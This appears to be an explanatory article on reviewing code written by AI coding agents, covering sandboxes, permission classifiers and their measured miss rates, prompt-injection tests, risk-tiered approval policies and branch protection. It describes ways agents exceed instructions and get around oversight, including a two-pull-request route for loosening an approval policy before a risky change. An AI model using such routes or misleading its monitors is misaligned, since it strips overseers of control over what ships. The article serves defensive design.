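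A combined verdict such as "two of three reviewers approve" hides the most important information. If the third reviewer ran the refund code and observed the wrong amount, the two approvals don't count against it, because they show only that two reviewers didn't find the error. In the system that Strategize Your Career describes, one proven finding is enough to request a correction, whether or not the other reviewers noticed it. Each finding there has a location, a claim, a reason why it matters, evidence, a next step and a level of confidence. A further line can record what the other reviewers did:

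| Field | Refund error |
|---|---|
| Location | The call to `order_total` in the refund code |
| Claim | Refunds are 100 times too small |
| Why it matters | A customer who is owed €59.90 gets about 60 cents |
| Evidence | For the same order, the old code requests 5,990 cents and the new code 59.9 |
| Next step | Keep `order_total` in cents and convert to euros on the order page |
| Confidence | High, because the reviewer ran both versions |
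| Other reviewers | Two reported nothing, and neither opened the refund code |

The last line shows that the reviewers didn't really disagree, because two of them never checked the refund amount. If one of them had run the refund code and seen the correct amount, somebody would need to find out why the runs differed.

How to settle a real disagreement depends on what it is about. If the reviewers disagree about what the code does, the stage should run it. If they disagree about what the ticket requires, as with the shared company accounts, only the requester can answer, and another vote would just add guesses. If they agree on the problem but not on how serious it is, the person reviewing the change should see both ratings and the reasons for them.

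Showing people every raw finding would bring back all the false alarms, so the summary can list confirmed findings first, then unresolved disagreements, then dismissed findings in a collapsed section. According to Qodex, which sells a competing product, each of Anthropic's findings has a collapsible section explaining why the system flagged it and how it verified it. Dismissed findings need similar explanations, because otherwise nobody else would notice when the coordinator dismisses a real defect. Neither Cloudflare's nor Anthropic's announcement gives the rate of such mistakes. A team could estimate it by having a person check a small random sample of dismissed findings each month.

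The summary should also list the reviewers that didn't finish, such as a security specialist that reached Cloudflare's five-minute limit, so that readers don't mistake a missing check for a clean result.

Human objections should also stay visible. When a developer replies "won't fix" to a finding, Cloudflare's system treats it as resolved. When a developer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator reads the explanation and either closes the discussion or replies with a counterargument. This keeps the same comment from returning after every edit. But a second person should have to approve before the author of a change can close a critical finding, and the record should keep the finding and the reason for rejecting it.

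When reviewers keep reporting the same confirmed problem, a team can write a deterministic check for it. The engineer behind Strategize Your Career did this after coding agents repeatedly put Java code in the wrong packages despite written instructions. An automated test now enforces the rule, so catching the mistake no longer depends on a reviewer noticing it or a coordinator accepting the report.

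## What does a sandbox guarantee, and what does it leave to review?

A reviewer that runs the refund code to check an amount is running unapproved code, so it needs a sandbox, just as the coding agent did when it wrote the change. The sandbox limits what the code can do while it runs inside, but doesn't show what the same code will do after the merge, when it runs with the shop's real data and permissions.

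### What a sandbox restricts

The sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely on the operating system, which already controls the files and connections each program can use. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's limits apply to every shell command the agent runs and every process that command starts. If a test script launches another program, that program runs under the same limits.

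By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds. Even in the project folder, it can't change some files, such as Claude Code's own settings, because editing them could give it more access. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks them.

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested address against a list of allowed ones, which starts empty. The proxy doesn't normally read encrypted traffic, so it controls where data goes but not what the data contains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can let data leak out of the sandbox.

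The sandbox can also remove a password or access token before the command starts, or replace it with a placeholder. With a placeholder, the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved addresses, so the command can log in to a service without holding the token. Claude Code does this only for credentials that the user lists.

Limits on memory and time stop a faulty program from using up the machine's resources. For example, Cloudflare limits the process that runs its reviewers to 2.5 GB of memory, and GitHub allows at most 59 minutes for the job that prepares its coding agent's environment.

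A permission rule checks the text of a command before it runs, so a rule that allows `make test` also allows whatever that command does, which may be much more than its name suggests. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on the running process, so they hold even if the command does something unexpected. But they hold only as far as the settings are right and the sandbox works. Some sandboxes failed in 2026, so a team shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone.

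### Safe in the sandbox, destructive in production

Suppose the shop's next ticket reads "Delete unpaid orders after 30 days." The coding agent adds a job that runs every night:

```python
def delete_unpaid_orders():
    cutoff = now() - timedelta(days=30)
    Order.query.filter(
        Order.paid_at.is_(None),
        Order.created_at < cutoff,
    ).delete()
```

The job works in the sandbox. The test database contains ten orders, three of which are unpaid and more than 30 days old, and the job deletes those three. It contacts no other servers and changes no files outside the project.

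In production, the shop also has orders from before 2023, when it kept payment dates in a different table, so their `paid_at` field is empty. On its first night, the job deletes 40,000 paid orders that the shop needs for its accounts.

As intended, the sandbox kept the job away from the real database, and therefore also from the records that would have exposed the mistake. Stricter limits wouldn't have helped, because deleting orders was the task in the ticket.

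Cloudflare had a failure of this kind on 20 February 2026. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare tells other networks where to send the traffic for them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a change to how the company managed these addresses made it withdraw some customers' prefixes by mistake.

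A cleanup task was supposed to ask a server only for the prefixes awaiting deletion. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, explains that the task tried to set a filter called `pending_delete`, but the server expected `pending_delete=true`. According to ilert, which sells incident management software, the server mishandled an empty value and returned every prefix, and the system treated the list as an instruction to remove them all. The faulty code had been in the shared codebase since 5 February. A reviewer could easily have approved the query, because the fault appeared only in combination with the server's code.

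### The layers around a change

A sandbox is one of several layers between a coding agent and the shop's customers. They are listed here in the order in which a change reaches them:

| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent's sandbox | The files, connections and processes that the agent's commands use | Access beyond the limits | Faulty code that the agent writes within the limits |
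| Check on requests to leave the sandbox | A proposed action and the user's instructions | A dangerous action, such as deleting a shared database | Whatever happens inside the sandbox |
| The reviewer's sandbox | How the old and new versions build and run | Defects that appear with the available test data | Behaviour that depends on production data, scale or permissions |
| Merge gate | The results of tests and reviews | A change that lacks a required result | Defects that no earlier check reported |
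| Staged deployment | Errors and measurements from real use | A visible fault, before it affects everyone | Silent or rare faults, and damage that a rollback can't repair |

The agent's sandbox allows the cleanup job because the job stays within its limits. The job doesn't trigger the check on outside actions, because writing a function in the project is an ordinary edit. The reviewer's sandbox is the first layer that could reveal the fault, and only if its test data includes an old order.

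### Three coding agents and their limits

Claude Code and Codex can run on a developer's own computer, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment on a server. These are the limits their makers describe:

| Coding agent | Where it can write | Network access by default | How it gets more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with the sandbox on | The project folder and a temporary folder | No addresses allowed | The user or a classifier approves, depending on the mode |
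| Codex | Usually the current workspace | Off | The user or a second agent approves |
| Copilot cloud agent | Its temporary environment, and one branch of the repository | GitHub's own services and a list of common package sources | An administrator adds addresses to the list |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and the local programs that connect the agent to other services run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has changed this default. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a few test commands to confirm that the sandbox is working.

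According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs without network access by default, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. But a user can choose a mode that removes the file and network limits.

A firewall limits network access in the Copilot agent's environment. GitHub says the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell, and that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. When the firewall blocks a connection, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer should read these warnings, because a blocked package download can explain why some tests never ran, and an attempt to contact an unknown server needs an explanation before anyone merges the change.

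The agent's code can also run outside its sandbox before the merge, when a build server runs the tests. Build servers often hold secrets, such as access tokens for publishing packages or deploying software. GitHub therefore treats the Copilot agent like an outside contributor, so its automated jobs don't start until a person with write access approves them. This delays the test results, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove the step. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A team that wants quick results could run the tests automatically in a job without secrets, and hold jobs that need secrets until after the review.

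### Checking requests to leave the sandbox

An agent sometimes has a good reason to leave its sandbox, such as downloading a package. A person who has to approve every such request soon does so out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many also write rules that let every Python command run unchecked, which can permit almost anything.

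*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI keeps Codex in a sandbox and has a second agent decide whether it may act outside it. For each request, the second agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, then approves or denies it. A denial includes a reason, so Codex can look for a safer way. After repeated denials, the system stops the session.

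In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found another way in 4 of the 7 denied cases and asked the user in the other 3, so the user received 3 questions instead of 720.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first pass flags suspicious actions and a slower second pass rechecks them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

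The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action, and keeps hostile text from files and web pages out of its input. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's instructions. A code reviewer that reads the agent's pull request description before the diff runs a similar risk.

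The published error rates vary widely with the test:

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Not measured | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of hostile text misleading the agent | 0.7% | Not measured |
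| Auto mode, at launch | 10,000 real actions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, at launch | 52 real actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, at launch | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, outside stress test | 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

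The 17% is about 9 actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history. The conformance problem applies to actions like this as well as to diffs.

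BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on the outside stress test. The test covered four kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches, and placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81.0%). Some of those 142 actions never reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the ones that did. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a recent model, and another Claude model labelled the actions with some human checking. Because the test focused on difficult boundary cases, the 81.0% doesn't describe everyday use, but it suggests that vague instructions make these checks much less reliable.

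For the August figures, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so a developer with a real database at stake might be more careful. Still, the decline suggests that a person's approval is more reliable if the sandbox and the automated check leave only a few requests to review.

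Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that use text the agent reads to redirect it. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so OpenAI's check was associated with a reduction of about two-thirds. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models, so most of the difference between the companies came from the underlying models. A competitor paid for this comparison, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

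Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. Even a small miss rate adds up over many actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week, of which 72,000 are requests, the same proportion as in OpenAI's sample. If 1 in 1,000 requests were dangerous and Auto-review missed 10% of those, about 7 dangerous actions would go ahead every week.

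Neither auto-review nor auto mode's classifier reviews the code that the agent writes. Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, and auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a classifier call because the team can review those edits later. A team that skips that review because auto mode is on has misunderstood what the classifier does.

### What a reviewer needs to run a change safely

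A reviewer should build and run the change in a new sandbox, not in the one where the agent wrote it. The old one may contain packages the agent installed by hand, leftover files or altered settings, any of which could make broken code seem to work. GitHub's automated reviewer runs in its own temporary environment, which by default uses the same setup file as the coding agent, but GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains that a team can write a separate one. The reviewer should take its setup file from the main branch, because otherwise a change could alter the conditions of its own review.

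The reviewer also needs clean copies of the code before and after the change, so that it can run the same test on both. In Haratian and colleagues' ADAPT system, an agent writes tests in one workspace, and the versions are compared in another. A tool copies only the new test files across, so any other changes the agent made while experimenting don't affect the comparison.

For the cleanup job, the reviewer can create one order for each situation that matters:

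| Order in the test database | Should the job delete it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, 45 days old | Yes | Deleted |
| Unpaid, 10 days old | No | Kept |
| Paid, 45 days old | No | Kept |
| Paid in 2021, with the payment date in the old table | No | Deleted |

The last row shows the defect, but the reviewer will include that case only if it searches the repository and finds that the shop once stored payments elsewhere. A copy of the production database would contain such orders, but it would also expose customers' data to a model and to unapproved code. It is safer for someone with production access to count the matching orders without deleting any. If the shop expects a few hundred and the count is 40,000, the team knows that something is wrong before merging the change.

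The reviewer should have read-only access to the repository, with a disposable copy for experiments, to limit the damage if text inside a change misleads it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a suitable design for agents in automated workflows. The agent can read the repository, but any comment or pull request it writes goes into a queue. After the agent finishes, other programs check the queue, allow only the types of action the team has chosen, limit their number, and remove secrets and unwanted content. A misled reviewer could still post a wrong comment, but it couldn't change the code.

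It shouldn't have secrets either. Build servers often pass access tokens to programs through environment variables, and a new process normally inherits all of them. Cloudflare filters these variables before it starts the coordinator of its AI reviewers. A simple version in Python could look like this:

```python
allowed = {"PATH", "HOME", "LANG"}
clean = {k: v for k, v in os.environ.items() if k in allowed}
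subprocess.run(["run-review"], env=clean, timeout=600)
```

This example lists the variables that the reviewer may have. Listing the ones to remove would be riskier, because somebody could add a new token and forget to update the list. The last line stops the review after ten minutes. The filter doesn't protect secrets in files, so the sandbox has to block access to those separately. The reviewer still has to contact its language model, which normally requires a key. In GitHub's design, a proxy outside the agent's container holds the key and adds it to the agent's requests.

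The reviewer and the author need separate accounts, or the merge gate can't distinguish independent review from self-approval. GitHub doesn't let the Copilot agent approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who asked for a change can't approve it either. The agent's commits carry its name and a digital signature, with the person who requested the work as co-author. A reviewer's account needs permission to read code and submit findings, but not to push changes.

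Somebody has to be able to check what the reviewer ran. A useful record includes the exact versions of the code, each setup step and command with its output and result, and any connection the sandbox blocked. Setup matters because if a setup step fails, GitHub's coding agent skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway. A reviewer that did the same might report no problems because half the tests couldn't run. GitHub's design for automated workflows keeps logs at the firewall, the model proxy and the gateway to other tools, so these logs don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

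### After the review

The merge gate should accept evidence only for the version the reviewer ran. If the coding agent pushes another commit afterwards, even a small one, the earlier results no longer cover the whole change. The gate can't compensate for a weak review. Trębacz and colleagues warned in their earlier work on code review that teams may start to treat a clean result as a guarantee.

Staged deployment limits the harm from defects that remain. The team releases the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, watches what happens, and gradually increases the share. If something goes wrong, it rolls back to the old version. This works well when a fault is frequent and visible. Refunds of 60 cents instead of €59.90 cause no error, so the shop would have to monitor the average refund to notice them.

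A small first stage can also miss rare faults. If the shop makes 500 refunds a day, a release to 1% of customers covers about 5 a day. A fault that affects 2% of refunds would appear about once every ten days, so the team may well move to the next stage before anyone sees it.

Rolling back the cleanup job would restore the old code but not the deleted orders. Releasing it to a few customers first wouldn't help either, because one run goes through the whole database. The limits have to be part of the job:

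```python
def retire_unpaid_orders():
    orders = find_unpaid_orders(days=30)
    if orders.count() > 500:
        raise TooManyOrders()
    orders.update({"hidden_at": now()})
```

This version hides orders instead of deleting them, and it stops if it finds more than 500. The shop can restore an order hidden by mistake, and a separate job can delete hidden orders permanently after a few months. Before switching it on, the team could run the job for a week with the last line replaced by one that only lists the orders, and compare the list with the payment records. The limit of 500 would have stopped the job on its first night. ilert lists the lack of safeguards on large deletions among the factors that made Cloudflare's outage worse.

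## When can an automated reviewer approve a change without a person?

An automated reviewer can reasonably approve a change alone when a missed defect would do little harm, the team could quickly undo the change, and the evidence comes from running the exact version to be merged. A corrected sentence on the shop's help page usually meets all three conditions, but a change to the nightly job that deletes old orders does not, no matter how many reviewers approve it. Most changes fall between these two, and vendors now sell tools that decide which ones need a person's review.

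When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, the company said the tool "won't approve PRs – that's still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. On 23 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which can review and repair pull requests and approve those that a team's policy allows.

### Claude Ship, from finding to approval

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes the three parts of Claude Ship. Code Review, the system of parallel agents and a verification step, looks for problems. PR Steward, which is in beta, fixes them and also handles failing tests, merge conflicts and comments from colleagues or other review tools, but it can't approve or merge anything. After each push it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it, and a developer can stop it by replying.

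Claude Approvals, also in beta, applies a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps as a file in the repository. The policy can refer to Code Review's findings or to classifiers that the team also describes in plain language. It can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve the rest.

An approval doesn't merge a change by itself, but GitHub's auto-merge setting merges a pull request as soon as it passes the merge gate. The Tech Portal, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that with this setting on and a policy that allows it, a change can be merged without human involvement.

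Anthropic gives the example of a small correction to its documentation, which had wrongly implied that a certain type of key could retrieve usage data for two of its subscription plans and had confused a customer. A product manager asked Claude Tag, the company's assistant in Slack, whether anybody was fixing this, and Claude Tag opened a pull request. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer and then Claude Approvals approved the change, and it was merged that evening. If the new sentence had also been wrong, somebody could have corrected it within minutes.

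ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The risk depends on how many defects the reviewer misses and what those defects can damage.

### How many defects get through

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes a month, and 20 of them contain a serious defect. The automated reviewer blocks 70% of the defective changes and wrongly blocks 5% of the others:

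- defective changes blocked = 20 × 0.70 = 14
- defective changes approved = 20 − 14 = 6
- sound changes blocked = 980 × 0.05 = 49
- all changes blocked = 14 + 49 = 63

One change in 50 was defective before the review, compared with one in 156 among the 937 approved changes. But customers are affected by the number of defects that reach the merged code. If coding agents double the number of changes and everything else stays the same, that number rises from 6 serious defects a month to 12. To get back to 6, the reviewer would have to catch 85% of the defects.

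The 70% is invented and may be too high. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a retrospective by Anthropic in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past production incidents. At that rate, about 13 of the 20 defects would escape. The reviewer probably catches a larger share of all bugs, because those behind incidents had already passed whatever checks were in place at the time and so were unusually hard to catch. Vaughan concludes that the other two thirds needed human judgment, but that doesn't follow, since any people who reviewed those changes had missed the bugs too.

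If an agent tries to repair the 49 wrongly blocked changes, it may break correct code as well as delay it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads certain colour values, and the review process then broke the fix. Imbue found that reviewers raised legitimate issues, but a weaker agent that addressed them sometimes changed more than the review had asked for. Giving the repairing agent softer instructions reduced the damage. Across the whole experiment, adding reviews had no statistically significant effect on the average score.

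Agents can also keep repairing a change indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team described a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A team that lets agents review and repair each other's work should limit them to perhaps three rounds and then call a person, because a change that still has findings after several repairs is no longer routine.

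### Sorting changes by risk

The Claude Code team has published the rules it uses for its own product. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that a classifier reads each change and decides whether it needs approval from no person, one or two. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* gives the tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
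| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

Changes to some parts of the code always need human review. Any other change needs it if its tier requires it or a separate classifier flags the change. Every finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes it with a reason.

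The tiers combine two questions, namely what the change touches and how easily the team can undo it. A policy should also ask how strong the evidence is. Applied to the shop, the three questions give different answers for changes of similar length:

| Change | What it touches | Can the shop undo the damage? | Best evidence before merging | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | Text | Yes, within minutes | The page displays correctly | Automated |
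| Show order totals in euros | The order page and, through a shared function, refunds | Only by correcting each refund | A run of the refund code | One person |
| Export invoices as CSV | Private data | No, once Bob has Alice's invoices | A run in which Bob requests them | One person |
| Delete old unpaid orders | Every order in the database | Only from a backup | A count of matching orders in production | Two people |

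Weak evidence is a better reason to move a change up a tier than strong evidence is to move one down, because tests can be wrong and some harm, such as leaking an invoice, can't be undone.

The number of changed lines is a bad substitute for these questions. *Auto-approval*, from the makers of the review tool cubic, lists small configuration edits and test-only changes among those that may not need a human reviewer. But the longer session timeout in the shop's CSV change was also a small configuration edit, and a pull request that touches only tests can loosen the check that the next change relies on.

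A team can assign tiers with fixed rules about file paths or with a model that reads the change. Path rules are predictable, and text inside the change can't affect their result. But they would have missed the refund problem, because the diff didn't touch the refund code. A model can follow calls between files, but it can also misjudge what it reads. It is safer to use both methods and let either one raise the tier but neither lower it. Cursor's Approval Agents work partly this way. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Cursor's documentation, the agent won't approve a change above the team's maximum risk level, or one where the bug or security reviewers report something that needs a person.

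For the shop, a policy in plain language could look like this:

An automated reviewer can approve a change without a person only if the change affects nothing except help pages, wording, or code behind a flag that is switched off. Every required check must also have run on the exact version being approved and passed, with no findings still open and no reviewer having stopped early.

Always ask two people about:
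- payments, sign-in and permissions
- database migrations and anything that deletes data
- this file, the merge rules and the reviewers' instructions

Ask one person about everything else.
```

The final line matters most because a policy that listed the dangerous changes and approved everything else would approve any dangerous change its author hadn't thought of.

### Protecting the policy and the approval

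A change can authorise itself if the approval tool reads its policy from the pull request under review. For example, if the policy says a person must approve changes to payments, a coding agent changing order totals could delete that line in the same pull request. Unblocked, a tool that scores the risk of changes, prevents this by using the policy on the default branch, which holds the merged code, and ignoring any policy edits in the pull request, according to its *Risk assessment*.

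An agent can still get around this with two pull requests. The first loosens the policy and changes nothing else, and the automated reviewer may approve it because the policy is a text file and can look like documentation. The second is then reviewed under the looser rule. The agent may only be trying to remove an obstacle, or it may be acting on hostile text it has read. Anthropic lists a compromised or misled agent that introduces a malicious change among the threats its own development process must stop. Changes to the policy file, the reviewers' instructions and the build settings therefore need approval from a person who didn't write them. Cursor's tool looks for `APPROVAL_POLICY.md` beside each changed file and in every folder above it, so a team has to protect that file name everywhere, including in folders that don't contain one yet.

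The merge gate needs the same care. On GitHub, a team sets it with branch protection, which determines what a pull request needs before it can be merged into a given branch. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* warns that requiring a number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the total. The course recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people a file in the repository names as responsible for each part of the code.

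Charlie Labs' *Repo safety*, a vendor's guide, adds that only people should be in the group of required reviewers, that agents should have no permission to bypass the rules, and that a new commit should cancel earlier approvals. Auto-merge waits for the same conditions, so it doesn't weaken these protections. An agent with stolen or borrowed credentials does weaken them, because GitHub can't distinguish between a person and an agent using that person's account.

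Many organisations have a two-person rule so that neither a dishonest employee nor someone who has stolen one account can put code into the product alone. An automated approval doesn't serve this purpose well. Suppose a dishonest developer at the shop writes a ticket asking for a page where support staff can download every customer's invoices. The coding agent builds it, and the automated reviewer confirms that the change does exactly what the ticket asks. Only one person has taken part, and she wrote the ticket that the reviewer checked the code against. A security review might object, but she could also describe the page as an approved internal tool. Anthropic's course therefore teaches that separation of duties exists only if branch protection requires a person's approval.

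The Claude Code team accepts less than that for much of its work. Its goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. This may be sensible for changes to wording and features behind flags. But a company that has promised customers or auditors a two-person rule shouldn't count the automated reviewer as the second person unless the promise allows it.

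### Trying a policy before relying on it

Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode before configuring branch protection to require its approval. In this mode, people still approve changes while the team watches what the tool would have decided. cubic has a similar shadow mode. The useful cases are those where the tool and a person disagree. For example, if the tool would have approved a change that a person sent back, the team can read the person's objection and decide whether the policy, the tool or the person was wrong.

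Because serious defects are rare, a trial with no observed defects is weaker evidence than it seems. A common rule of thumb is that if a team sees no defects in *n* approvals, the highest plausible defect rate is about 3 / *n*. After 300 approvals with no observed defects, the true rate could still be 1%. For the reviewer in the example, one in 156 approvals is defective, and it would have about a one in seven chance of completing a 300-approval trial without a visible failure. These estimates assume that people notice every defect during the trial.

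The team can learn more for the same effort by testing the policy on past changes that caused incidents. It can take 40 of them, apply the policy to each as it stood before the merge, and count how many the tool would have approved. After the switch, a person should still read a random sample of the approved changes in full. At one defect per 156 changes, most monthly samples of 50 will contain none, but they will quickly show whether the classifier is putting payment code in the lowest tier.

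Claude Approvals has no base charge, but a policy that relies on Claude's review triggers a paid Code Review, even during a trial in observe-only mode. Anthropic advises starting with a single repository and a monthly spending limit.

### How much should people still read?

Some teams want a person to approve every change, others only the risky ones, and a few want nobody to read code at all. The earlier example, at the doubled volume of 2,000 changes, can be used to compare these policies. Suppose that 400 of the changes are risky and contain 30 of the 40 serious defects. Suppose also that the automated reviewer makes the same errors as before, and that a person who reads the changes it approved catches two thirds of the defects it missed in them.

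| What people read | Changes to read | Serious defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Approved changes that are risky | About 360 | 6 |
| All approved changes | About 1,870 | 4 |

People catch about one defect for every 60 risky changes they read, and about one for every 760 routine changes. If a change takes 15 minutes to read, catching a defect takes about 15 hours in the risky group and 190 hours in the routine group. Reading every change is worthwhile only if a defect in a routine change typically does enough harm to justify 190 hours of reading, and a good policy keeps changes that could do that much harm out of the routine group.

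*A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) supports the middle position, recommending that deep human review be reserved for changes where a mistake would do serious harm. In July, Willison (2026) reported from an interview that people on Anthropic's team still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code by hand. The weak point of this approach is sorting changes by risk. If the classifier put 10 of the 30 defective risky changes into the routine group, 8 defects would escape instead of 6, and the people reviewing the risky group would have no way of noticing.

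Those who want a person to review every change can argue that the table underestimates people, since a colleague may know about plans that no file records and makes different mistakes from a model. But the table also overestimates people by assuming that someone would read 1,870 changes as carefully as 360. On average, that person would read 155 sound changes before each defective one, all with a note that the automated reviewer had found nothing wrong. Anthropic's hired testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted, which suggests that this person's attention would decline too.

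If people approve whatever the reviewer passes, the outcome in the last row of the table becomes the same as in the first, and 12 defects escape even though a person approved every change. It isn't clear how common this is. ITPro reports that half of developers don't check AI-generated code because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's, but most respondents to the LeadDev survey said that developers still read it.

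*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) draws on one developer's logs of 51 occasions when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them (57%), the second model found a bug that the developer considered serious. The rate for ordinary changes is probably lower, since developers may ask for a second opinion mainly on changes that worry them. The logs also don't show whether a second review by Claude would have found the same bugs. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat "no findings" from one model as evidence that a risky change is sound.

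### When nobody reads the code

The most radical approach, which some call a software factory, removes people from code review. People specify what the software should do, agents write and review the code, and the team checks how the running program behaves. bedwards, a developer who favours merging without human review, argues that the quality of a model's review doesn't drop because of fatigue, haste or the length of a change. Tests, linters and an agent's review still run, and a change that passes merges within minutes.

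A reviewer with steady attention can still be wrong. A model that has no information about the refund code's dependence on `order_total` will miss the problem every time. When no person reads the change, catching a problem depends on whether someone thought to check the right behaviour. For the CSV export, the team could write a scenario in which Bob tries to download Alice's invoices, keep it where the coding agent can't read it, and run it against every new version. That would catch the leak more reliably than a tired colleague. But someone would have to remember the old payment table to write a scenario for orders from before 2023.

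Some requirements, such as keeping the code easy to change, also have little visible effect on how the software behaves. The approach therefore suits software whose failures are visible and easy to reverse, such as an internal reporting tool, much better than payment software. The team reviews scenarios instead of diffs, and it needs to protect those scenarios from the coding agent as much as it protects the approval policy.

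### Responsibility and understanding

Somebody has to answer for it when the shop's automated reviewer approves a change that loses customers' money, but companies don't agree on who. In a survey by CloudBees (2026), which sells software delivery tools, 46% of technology leaders at large companies said that responsibility for failures of AI-generated code falls to the chief technology officer or the head of engineering. Only 7% named the developer who shipped the pull request. In the LeadDev survey, the most common answer was the person who had requested the change. The two surveys asked different questions, but a team still can't assume that everyone agrees on who is responsible if nobody has said so.

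The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it". The author of a change and an engineer on weekly duty watch it after release, whether or not anyone else approved it, so responsibility falls on somebody who can act. Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* explains that an engineer who sees the work only at the final approval is responsible for it without having had control over it, because by then the code exists and rejecting it seems to slow everyone down. Photoroom wants the accountable person to take part when the team refines the ticket and instructs the agent.

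An automated approval policy also needs an owner. If a change was in the lowest tier under that policy, the author followed the rules, and the person who approved the policy should answer for them. To trace responsibility later, the team needs a record of the policy version, the findings and the exact code behind each approval.

People also lose shared knowledge of the code when they stop reading changes. Wang describes building that knowledge as one of the two jobs of code review, next to finding problems. InfoQ reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, but the same is true of most large programs that people wrote, so complete understanding is too high a standard. A better test is whether each part of the system has somebody who understands it well enough to make a decision when the agents are wrong or unavailable.

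Engineers at Anthropic increasingly use Claude to get the background to a change. The company's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends asking Claude instead of looking for the change's author. This works for learning what the code does, but Claude's account of the reasons behind it depends on good tickets.

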